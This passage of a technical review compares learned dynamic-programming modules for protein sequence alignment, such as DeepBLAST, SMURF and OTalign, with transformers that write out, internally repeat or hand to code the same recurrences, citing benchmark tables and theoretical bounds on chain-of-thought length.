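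On more than 120,000 held-out TM-align alignments, DeepBLAST had a median precision and recall of 87%. This is a mild test because the training pairs came from the same source. Hamamsy and colleagues also tested it on two sets of alignments that experts curated by hand. Malidup contains distant homologs that arose when part of a protein was duplicated, and Malisam contains pairs with similar shapes but no known common ancestor. The table gives the mean F1 for pairing the right positions.

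| Method | Input | Malidup | Malisam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needleman–Wunsch | sequences | 0.098 | 0.025 |
| Smith–Waterman | sequences | 0.114 | 0.031 |
| DeepBLAST | sequences | 0.265 | 0.066 |
| Mammoth-local | structures | 0.483 | 0.187 |
| TM-align | structures | 0.576 | 0.393 |
| Dali | structures | 0.791 | 0.619 |

BLAST and HMMER, two standard search programs, scored at most 0.02 because their filters rejected nearly all the pairs. DeepBLAST more than doubled the scores of the classical recurrences but was far behind every program that could use the structures. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes DeepBLAST as performing similarly to structure-based methods. This description is based on a different measure, how well the two structures overlap when superimposed according to the alignment. On that measure, DeepBLAST's trend resembled Mammoth's on Malidup.

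*OTalign* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) independently tested DeepBLAST on the two parts of SABmark, a benchmark of more than 29,000 protein pairs, and separated the results by sequence similarity.

| Method | F1, about 18% identical | F1, about 11% identical |
|---|---|---|
| Needleman–Wunsch | 0.334 | 0.118 |
| HHalign | 0.454 | 0.196 |
| DeepBLAST | 0.518 | 0.283 |

HHalign is a stronger classical method that compares statistical profiles of whole protein families. DeepBLAST's lead over HHalign grew from 0.064 to 0.087 as the proteins became less alike, but DeepBLAST's own benchmark score nearly halved. As with the RNA programs, the drop must come mainly from the scores the network supplies to the dynamic program.

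The training data may have contributed. Hamamsy and colleagues left out alignments with more than ten gaps in a row and pairs whose structures were not very similar (a TM-score below 0.6, where 1 means identical). They report that DeepBLAST does poorly on long insertions and deletions, which are common between distant relatives. DeepBLAST penalizes every skipped letter separately, so they suggest a recurrence that penalizes opening a gap more than extending one.

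### Learning to align without correct alignments

DeepBLAST needs known structures for its training targets. Petti and colleagues instead trained an alignment module according to how useful its output was to another model. They converted each amino acid and its neighbours into a vector of 512 numbers and used the dot product of two vectors as the match score. A smoothed Smith–Waterman recurrence then aligned each member of a protein family to one reference member. Stacking the results gives a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one row per protein and one column per position in the reference.

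Their first application was contact prediction, the task of finding amino acids that touch in the folded protein. If two positions touch, a mutation at one often leads to a compensating mutation at the other, so their columns in the alignment vary together across the family. GREMLIN, a standard program, fits a statistical model to the columns and infers the contacts from the model's parameters, but it treats the alignment as given.

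Petti and colleagues' SMURF learns both an alignment module and a statistical model of a protein family. It first trains the alignment module to make each aligned sequence resemble the family average, which favours columns dominated by one or a few amino acids. It then hides some amino acids and trains both together to predict them. SMURF is trained separately on each family, without reference alignments or known structures.

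Petti and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under a curve (AUC) that tracks how many of the top predicted contacts are correct. Across 193 protein families, SMURF's median AUC gain over a similarly trained GREMLIN with a fixed alignment was 0.007. For families cut to at most 128 sequences, it was 0.002. On 17 RNA families the median gain was 0.02, even though they had tuned the settings on proteins. These are small improvements, but SMURF matched a mature alignment program without any examples of correct alignments. Replacing the recurrence with a simpler differentiable procedure reduced performance substantially.

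SMURF's alignments were also more consistent than those of HHblits, which supplied GREMLIN's alignments. The module aligns each protein to the reference separately, so the recurrence does not force two near-identical relatives to line up the same way. To check consistency, Petti and colleagues extracted the alignment each table implied for every pair of its proteins and scored it with BLOSUM.

### Optimising alignments through AlphaFold2

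In another experiment, Petti and colleagues attached the same module to AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting a protein's structure. AlphaFold2 takes a multiple sequence alignment as input and outputs a structure with a confidence estimate. They chose four targets from the CASP14 contest for which AlphaFold2's accuracy depended strongly on how the alignment was made. For each target, they sent gradients back through AlphaFold2 to the alignment module and adjusted the module to raise the confidence. They ran this 180 times per target with different settings and kept the alignment that gave the highest confidence.

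Confidence rose on all four targets, and the predicted structure improved on three. The table gives the distance between the predicted and true structures for those three, in ångströms (lower is better). The standard alignments came from the search program MMseqs2 and contained the same proteins as the learned ones. The last column gives the results after Petti and colleagues removed the most distant relatives from the standard alignment.

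| Target | Standard alignment | Learned alignment | Standard, distant relatives removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1039-D1 | 7.62 | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| T1064-D1 | 3.46 | 1.47 | 12.11 |
| T1070-D1 | 9.91 | 2.75 | 4.51 |

On the fourth target, T1043-D1, AlphaFold2 became more confident without becoming more accurate.

The learned alignments were poor as alignments. In T1039-D1, MMseqs2 lined up a short pattern that nearly all the relatives share, but the learned alignment scattered it across different columns. Some pairs of nearly identical proteins were aligned to the reference in completely different ways. On all four targets, the learned alignments were far less consistent than the standard ones by the BLOSUM check, the opposite of the SMURF result.

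For any set of match scores, the recurrence correctly gave the highest probability to the alignment with the highest total. But training changed the match scores only to increase confidence, which does not require corresponding amino acids to share a column. SMURF used the same module with an objective that favours orderly columns, and its alignments were sensible. The training objective can therefore lead a correct module to a wrong answer, even when the final output improves. Petti and colleagues compare the alignments trained for confidence to adversarial images, which make a classifier confident without looking like anything to a person. They suggest penalising inconsistency, but did not test this.

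It is unclear why scrambled alignments helped. For T1039-D1, discarding every relative but the closest did almost as well, so scrambling the others may have reduced their influence. But for T1064-D1, removing two proteins that were almost certainly unrelated to the target made the standard prediction much worse. The effect of an alignment on AlphaFold2 evidently depends on more than whether its pairings are right. The experiment can't show how common this is, because it covered only four targets, all chosen for their sensitivity.

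### Comparing embeddings directly

A protein language model's embeddings already contain much of the information that an alignment uses. Whether the recurrence is still needed depends on whether the task is to search a database for related proteins or to work out which positions correspond.

Methods without an alignment recurrence do very well at search. Hamamsy and colleagues paired DeepBLAST with TM-Vec, which compresses each protein into one vector and predicts structural similarity from the angle between two vectors. On protein domains with little sequence similarity, TM-Vec's top match belonged to the right group of homologs for 88% of queries, compared with 85% for Foldseek, which compares structures, and 49% for HHblits. A version of TM-Vec trained on a different collection of structures scored 71%, so the result depends heavily on the training data.

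Cohn, Gumaste and colleagues (2026), in *PROTOCOL*, keep a vector for every amino acid. They match each amino acid in the query to the most similar one anywhere in the candidate protein, then sum these similarities to score the candidate. The matches can be in any order, and several amino acids can match the same one, so the method produces no alignment.

Cohn and colleagues tested PROTOCOL on superfamilies (broad groups of homologs) that were absent from training, and measured how many of the top ten results were true relatives. PROTOCOL scored 89.5% and MMseqs2 61.8%. The same language model, trained in the same way but with one averaged vector per protein, scored 67.8%, so comparing individual amino acids helped a lot. These results do not show that the recurrence is useless for search, because MMseqs2's lower score could come from its fixed score table. Cohn and colleagues did not test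 an alignment recurrence on PROTOCOL's embeddings.

Recent methods mostly still use the recurrence to compute alignments, but no longer train through it. *pLM-BLAST* runs a modified Smith–Waterman algorithm on embeddings without training a specialised model, and *Inferring Local Protein Structural Similarity from Sequence Alone* describes a similar method based on the cosine similarity of embeddings.

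OTalign, the method of Kim and colleagues, first solves an optimal transport problem. It treats each protein as mass spread over its amino acids and finds the lowest-penalty way to move one distribution onto the other, where moving mass between similar embeddings incurs little penalty. Mass can also appear or disappear for a penalty, which corresponds to a gap. The solution gives match scores and a separate gap penalty for each position, which an ordinary Needleman–Wunsch recurrence uses to compute an alignment.

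Kim and colleagues compared OTalign with DeepBLAST and with PLMAlign, which scores pairs of positions directly from their embeddings, using the same language model for all three. On the SABmark pairs with about 18% identity, the F1 scores were 0.565 for OTalign, 0.518 for DeepBLAST and 0.469 for PLMAlign. At about 11% identity, they were 0.330, 0.283 and 0.253. Training through the recurrence therefore beat direct comparison, and transport beat both. With a different language model, OTalign's scores rose to 0.594 and 0.358. Within one family of language models, accuracy peaked at 650 million parameters and fell at 3 billion.

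OTalign can also improve the language model by sending gradients through the transport problem. This raised the F1 of an older model by 30.5% on the more similar pairs, with the Needleman–Wunsch step unchanged. Better alignments also helped AlphaFold2 use known structures as templates, improving its predictions for 13 of 17 targets from the CASP15 contest. The mean TM-score rose only from 0.481 to 0.501.

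A differentiable recurrence still helps when aligning a whole family at once. *learnMSA2* (Becker and Stanke, 2024) fits a hidden Markov model, a statistical profile of the family, to unaligned sequences and their embeddings. A recurrence sums over every possible alignment of each sequence to the profile, and training makes the sequences more probable under the model. On average, learnMSA2 aligned almost 6 percentage points more columns correctly than the best program that uses only amino acids, with a larger advantage for families whose sequences are dissimilar. However, it usually needs about 1,000 sequences, and its accuracy still falls when a family becomes very large.

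The growing supply of predicted structures weakens the case for aligning distantly related proteins from sequence alone. *SSAlign* puts the AlphaFold database at more than 214 million structures, and *LoL-align* describes a structure aligner that is much more sensitive to distant homologs than TM-align or Dali and 5 to 20 times as fast. But structure aligners need accurate structures. Hamamsy and colleagues found that AlphaFold2 predicted poor structures for several bacteriocins, antimicrobial molecules made by bacteria, often with fewer than 50 amino acids. TM-Vec, working from sequences, separated the classes of bacteriocin better than TM-align did with the predicted structures.

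## Language models with no built-in module

In every system from the maze planners to DeepBLAST, a person chose the recurrence, or at least its outline, and built it into the network. General language models could make that work unnecessary. Their training data include textbooks on DP, so they can recognise that a problem calls for it, write down a recurrence and carry it out, either by filling in the table as text or by writing a program. The same model can move from a knapsack problem to a shortest-path problem without any change to its layers, whereas a module built for one recurrence is useless for the others. The strongest version of the case against modules is that ordinary software already executes DP perfectly, so the only difficult step was choosing the recurrence, which language models can now do.

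That argument combines three abilities that models have to different degrees. Designing an algorithm means finding the subproblems and the recurrence. Running it through a tool means giving a program to a computer and reading the result. Executing it inside the network means computing every table entry with the model's own layers, whether the model writes the entries out or keeps them in its vectors. The models' programming-contest results are good evidence that they can design algorithms, but ordinary computers ran the submitted programs, so the results don't show that the models could have filled in the tables themselves.

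### Filling in the table as text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but a DP on a large input needs many steps in sequence. Writing out intermediate results gets around this, because everything the model writes becomes input for what it writes next. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this theoretically for DP. Its chain of thought lists the index and value of each table entry in a valid order, then gives the answer. To write an entry, the transformer computes the next index, uses attention to copy the earlier values the recurrence needs, and applies the recurrence in the small networks between its attention layers.

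They prove that a transformer of constant size can do this for a broad class of DPs. The table's size must be at most polynomial in the input length, and small networks must be able to approximate the recurrence and the rule for the next index. Each entry must also depend on a bounded number of inputs and earlier entries, which seems to exclude any recurrence that takes a maximum over a long list.

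The longest increasing subsequence problem shows how to meet that last condition. The task is to find the longest increasing series in a list of numbers, keeping their order but skipping any that don't fit. The usual recurrence compares each number with every earlier one. Feng and colleagues spread the comparison over several entries. Let L(j, k) be the length of the best series that ends at number j, if only the first k numbers may come just before it. Then L(j, 0) = 1, and

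L(j, k) = the larger of L(j, k − 1) and, if number k is smaller than number j, L(k, k − 1) + 1.

In the list 2, 5, 3, 4, the entries for the final 4 are 1, 2, 2 and 3. The value rises to 2 because 4 can follow the 2, stays there because 5 is too large to come before 4, and rises to 3 because 4 can follow 2 and 3. Each entry depends on only two earlier ones, but a list of 100 numbers takes 5,050 entries instead of 100.

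The construction also rounds each output to the nearest valid value before the next step, so small errors disappear instead of growing. The same happens in graph neural networks with discrete states.

Transformers cannot solve some DPs without a chain of thought. Feng and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth can directly decide whether strings of every length fit a grammar, which is the problem CKY solves, even if the transformer's width grows polynomially with the length. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture that very shallow circuits cannot compute everything that slightly deeper ones can. A transformer that answers directly behaves like a shallow circuit, and each word in a chain of thought makes the circuit deeper.

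The positive theorem guarantees a suitable transformer for each maximum input length, but the weights can differ between maximum lengths and can grow as the maximum increases. It therefore doesn't guarantee a single network for all input lengths, and it doesn't show that training would find any of these networks.

### How long the chain has to be

Writing out a whole table takes much more computation as the inputs get longer. Edit distance is the lowest total cost of the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. Computing it takes a table of 441 entries for two strings of 20 letters and about a million for two strings of 1,000. Researchers have trained models to skip steps, but the models can skip only so many.

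In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove lower limits on the length of the chain of thought for a simplified transformer whose attention heads each look at exactly one position. Their simplest case is parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. They show that a portion of the input bits can be fixed so that every vector in the network depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Each symbol in the chain then also depends on only a few bits, and fixing those bits fixes the symbol. If the chain is much shorter than the input, every symbol, including the final answer, can be fixed this way while many bits are still free. Flipping any free bit changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer must sometimes be wrong. A correct chain therefore has to grow in proportion to the input's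 length.

The same method gives similar bounds for the middle digits of a product, the median of a list, and whether one node of a graph can reach another. For the graph problem, the chain's length must grow with the number of edges times the number of digits in a node's name, and breadth-first search written out as text matches this bound. Finding a shortest path also shows whether a route exists, so it needs a chain at least that long. A graph neural network updates along all edges at once and needs only one round per step of the route. In a random graph with 1,000 nodes and 2,500 edges, five or six rounds reach most nodes.

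In experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, transformers learned parity when the chain gave only every second or third step, but not when it skipped many more. Chains of meaningless dots helped much less than real steps. The bounds apply to the worst case and to an idealised form of attention, and Amiri and colleagues do not settle whether ordinary attention allows shorter chains that models can also learn in training. They suggest tools as one way around the limits.

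### What training finds

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on a million examples at each of several problem sizes, with lists of up to 100 numbers for the subsequence problem and strings averaging up to 20 letters for edit distance. When the training data included chains of thought, networks with three layers were almost always right. Networks that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, even with five layers. But the dynamic programming tests used the same problem sizes as the training data. The only test on longer problems used arithmetic. A network trained on 1 to 15 operators still did well on 16 to 18, though these problems were only slightly longer.

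An early test of a DP at larger sizes went badly. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, asked models to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are neighbours. If D(i) is the best sum from position i onward, and aᵢ is the number there, then

D(i) = the largest of D(i + 1), aᵢ + D(i + 2) and 0.

For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the values from right to left are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8, and the best choice is the 3 and the 5. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 142,000 examples, 80% of all lists of up to five whole numbers between −5 and 5. The model was nearly perfect on the remaining lists of those lengths but failed on lists of six to ten numbers. Training on worked solutions that spelled out every step of the recurrence did not fix this. They concluded that the model was matching pieces of calculations from its training data and had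 not learned a general procedure.

The notation may have contributed to the failures on longer lists. The worked solutions label each entry by its position, starting from the end of the list, so a list of five numbers begins with entry 4 and a list of ten begins with entry 9. No entry above 4 appeared in training, so a network could have learned the recurrence for the labels it had seen and still been unable to apply it to entry 9. Mahdavi and colleagues similarly traced failures on CLRS to position numbers. The experiment is also more than three years old, and GPT-3's results are a poor guide to current models.

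A model that has learned the right step must still repeat it without a mistake. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of a perfect run of L steps as (1 − ε)^L, where ε is the chance of an error at each step. They trained small transformers on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. Their best network solved 81% of the larger block-stacking puzzles, whose solutions grow slowly and whose moves depend only on the top of each stack. On three other puzzles, no network solved more than 0.1% of the larger instances.

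The knapsack table for 100 items and a capacity of 275 has 27,600 entries. If a model gets one entry in 10,000 wrong on average, its chance of producing a perfect table is about 6%. At one in a million, the chance is 97%. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because errors away from the best selection may do no harm and a model can check its own work, but they show why a method that works on small tables may fail on large ones.

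*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can find a step that still works on longer problems, though not for DP. It studies state tracking, where a system starts in a known state and a list of actions changes it one step at a time. Each new state depends on the previous one, as in a recurrence, but there are no alternatives to compare. The proof is for a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent to write out every state.

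How far a network generalises depends on the actions. On a dial with six positions, exactly one rotation leads from any position to any other. With such actions, a network trained on short problems can solve much longer ones. If the actions instead shuffle five objects and the task is to follow one of them, 24 different shuffles move it from any given place to any other. The network then learns to give some attention to irrelevant actions, and these distractions add up as the list grows, so it can solve problems only a constant factor longer than those in training. This effect is related to the dispersion of softmax attention over large sets.

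Self-training removes this limit in the theory. The network solves problems somewhat longer than those it has seen, trains on its own solutions, and doubles the length it can handle in each round. The proof doesn't cover table-filling DP, which is harder than either kind of state tracking because each step has to find several earlier entries that may be far back in the chain.

### Repeating a layer instead of writing words

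A transformer can also execute an algorithm in its vectors by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. They used graphs in which some nodes have given numbers and every other node adds, subtracts or multiplies its parents' values modulo 23. This computation is close to a DP without the maximum.

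Each pass through the block should compute the nodes one level deeper in the graph, and the training loss after each pass covers every node the network should have computed by then. Between passes, the network rounds its state at each position to a kind of symbol, a variable, an operation and a value, each chosen from a fixed list. Training also corrupts a few values so that the network learns to repair mistakes.

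All the networks trained on graphs of at most 32 nodes, and an answer counted as correct only if every node was right. An ordinary transformer that wrote out the calculation was nearly perfect up to 32 nodes but got worse quickly beyond about 40. The repeated block, with a loss after each pass but no rounding, stayed accurate on larger graphs than the transformer did, and its accuracy fell slowly as the graphs grew. With rounding and error repair added, it was nearly perfect at every size up to 128 nodes.

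This is good evidence that a transformer can carry out a long calculation internally, but a poor argument against building in structure. The model relied on repetition, hints and discrete states, which also helped graph neural networks learn algorithms. Altabaa and colleagues chose the parts of the state to fit the task and scaled the number of passes with the depth of the graph. No value can exceed 22, so a short list covers them all, whereas the totals in a knapsack or shortest-path table keep growing. The network also has only 128 variable names, so a larger graph would need new ones.

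Repetition alone helps much less. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (*Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, 2026) trained transformers that choose how many times to apply a block to each word or symbol, up to a limit. One version chooses the number in advance, and another decides after each pass whether to continue. On 23 tasks from a text version of CLRS, including shortest paths and several table-filling DPs, both learned to use more passes on larger inputs, without being trained on which inputs were harder.

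Yet accuracy fell sharply at sizes missing from the training data, even when the data included both smaller and larger sizes. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned "size-specific solutions". They trained the networks on questions and answers without intermediate steps, and on CLRS they allowed at most six passes, too few for many of the larger problems. The contrast with the network of Altabaa and colleagues therefore doesn't isolate one cause, but it does show that a network can spend more computation on harder inputs without learning an algorithm.

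### Running the code

The comparison by Tong and colleagues, in which six models gained almost nothing from code until a computer ran it, also measures how well models design an algorithm separately from how well they carry it out. In 33.1% of cases, the program gave the right answer when a computer ran it, but the model that wrote it got the wrong answer by tracing it in words. The reverse happened in 1.6% of cases. Since 48.8% of the programs were right, a model that wrote a correct program traced it to the correct answer only about a third of the time.

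They also ran a smaller test on two much stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using 350 problems.

| Model | Reasoning in words | Tracing its own code | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 149 of 350 (43%) | 145 of 350 (41%) | 175 of 324 (54%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174 of 330 (53%) | 116 of 158 (73%) | 107 of 138 (78%) |

The gap between reasoning in words and running code is smaller than for the six weaker models, but the percentages are hard to compare because they are out of different totals. The scoring apparently leaves out answers that the grading program couldn't read. If those answers count as wrong, GPT-5.4's scores become 43%, 41% and 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6's become 50%, 33% and 31%, which would make running code the worst of the three methods for Claude. The test shows that both models often failed when they worked by hand, but it is weak evidence of how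 much a tool helps them. Newer models have replaced both and probably do better by every method.

The benchmark may also be harsher than it looks. On the tasks that take about n log n steps, which include sorting, the six weaker models scored zero by every method, even when a computer ran their code. At least one of them could very likely write a working sort, so the required answer format or the grading probably caused some of these zeros. Scores were also zero throughout on the tasks that take about n³ steps, which include dynamic programs, and the format or grading may have caused some of those zeros too.

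Even with a tool, the design step can still go wrong. Of the programs that failed, 70% ran but returned a wrong answer, 12% crashed, 9% had syntax errors and 9% ran out of time. Wrong answers are the most worrying failures because they produce no error message. But a program can be checked once, against a slow and obviously correct method on small inputs, and then reused, whereas a written chain of thought needs a new check for every problem.

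### Were the networks without modules given a fair chance?

Since the first value iteration networks, researchers have made the case for modules partly by comparing them with ordinary networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* that similar comparisons were unfair in a neighbouring field, which searches for policies written as short programs. Papers in that field had reported that programs handle unfamiliar situations much better than neural networks do.

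In a car-racing simulator, networks had crashed on new tracks while programs finished. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded by driving slowly, so they halved the weight on forward speed in the networks' reward. With this change, 13 of 30 networks learned to finish laps of one training track. Of those 13, 76% also finished on one new track and 69% on another. On a harder training track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to finish, but all four also finished on two new tracks.

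Their other example is Karel, a set of tasks on a grid. The programs could sense only the squares next to the agent, but one of the earlier networks had received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited view as the programs, plus its own last action. The table shows average scores (maximum 1) on 100-by-100 grids after training on grids no larger than 12 by 12.

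| Task | Program | Network with the whole grid | Simple network with a limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Much of this applies to DP modules. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi eliminated all their premature floods by removing one input, the neighbour count. Požgaj and colleagues improved backtracking by withholding the item values. Bogin and colleagues' chart parser owed part of its advantage to a rule that a phrase's meaning depends only on its own words. In each case, restricting information produced some of the improvement that a reader might credit to the recurrence, and a network without a recurrence could use the same restriction.

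Some baselines were also weak. In the Warcraft tests, ResNet18 had to output a whole path. A stronger baseline would predict the cost of each square and then pass the costs to a solver. Spitzer and Sanson found this approach competitive with the noise method on other data, but it needs the true costs as training labels, which the Warcraft networks did not have.

The remedy stops working when a problem requires DP. With a limited view, the Karel network can leave a maze by following the right-hand wall, a rule that needs no memory and works at any size. The score measures only whether the agent escapes. Finding the shortest way out requires comparing routes, and therefore storing partial answers. Wall following doesn't compare routes, and neither does dead-end filling, the method that the recurrent maze network resembled.

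Rajabpour and colleagues make this point themselves with a maze that has few walls to follow. FunSearch, a system that repeatedly has a language model propose programs and keeps the best ones, found breadth-first search after 21 rounds. The program scored 1.00 on both 20-by-20 and 100-by-100 maps, while a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.09 and 0.11. By their own standard the comparison isn't quite even, because breadth-first search can jump between distant squares while the network's agent has to walk. It still adds to the case against modules, because the language model found the algorithm and ordinary code ran it.

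A fixed module's exactness on larger inputs follows from its recurrence, not from any benchmark, so the critique doesn't affect it. In RNA folding, the stronger baselines were folding programs that used measured energies. Fairer tests there showed that the learned scores added little, but both programs still used the recurrence.

### What a module still offers

Supporters of built-in modules can first argue that they are faster and need less computation. A chain of thought that fills in a knapsack table of 27,600 entries must write at least one symbol for each entry, and usually several, while a program fills the same table in a fraction of a second. Amiri and colleagues note that some models already produce millions of symbols for a single task. Speed also matters for the neuro-algorithmic game policies, which solve a new shortest-path problem at every move, and for training, which repeats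 such calculations for every example. This is a strong argument against written reasoning but not against tools, because a program written by a language model runs as fast as one written by a person.

A program written by a language model is as reliable as a fixed module once somebody has checked it. A chain of thought has no such guarantee, and neither does a transformer that repeats a layer, unless a proof covers its trained weights, as Mohsenvand's proof does for some networks.

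Tools don't answer the objection that some problems come without scores. A model that can see a Warcraft map might recognise the forests and mountains and write Dijkstra's algorithm, but the map doesn't show how costly a forest is compared with a mountain. Those costs have to be inferred from example paths, by finding values that make those paths the lowest-cost ones. A program could do this by trial and error for a handful of terrain types, but that wouldn't work for the roughly 800,000 parameters of MXfold2's scoring network. The usual solution is to send the error signal back through the recurrence or, as Vlastelica and colleagues did, around an exact solver.

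A language model could also write that training code, including the smoothed recurrence and its backward pass. The model would then replace the researcher who picks the recurrence, but the system it built would still contain a DP module.
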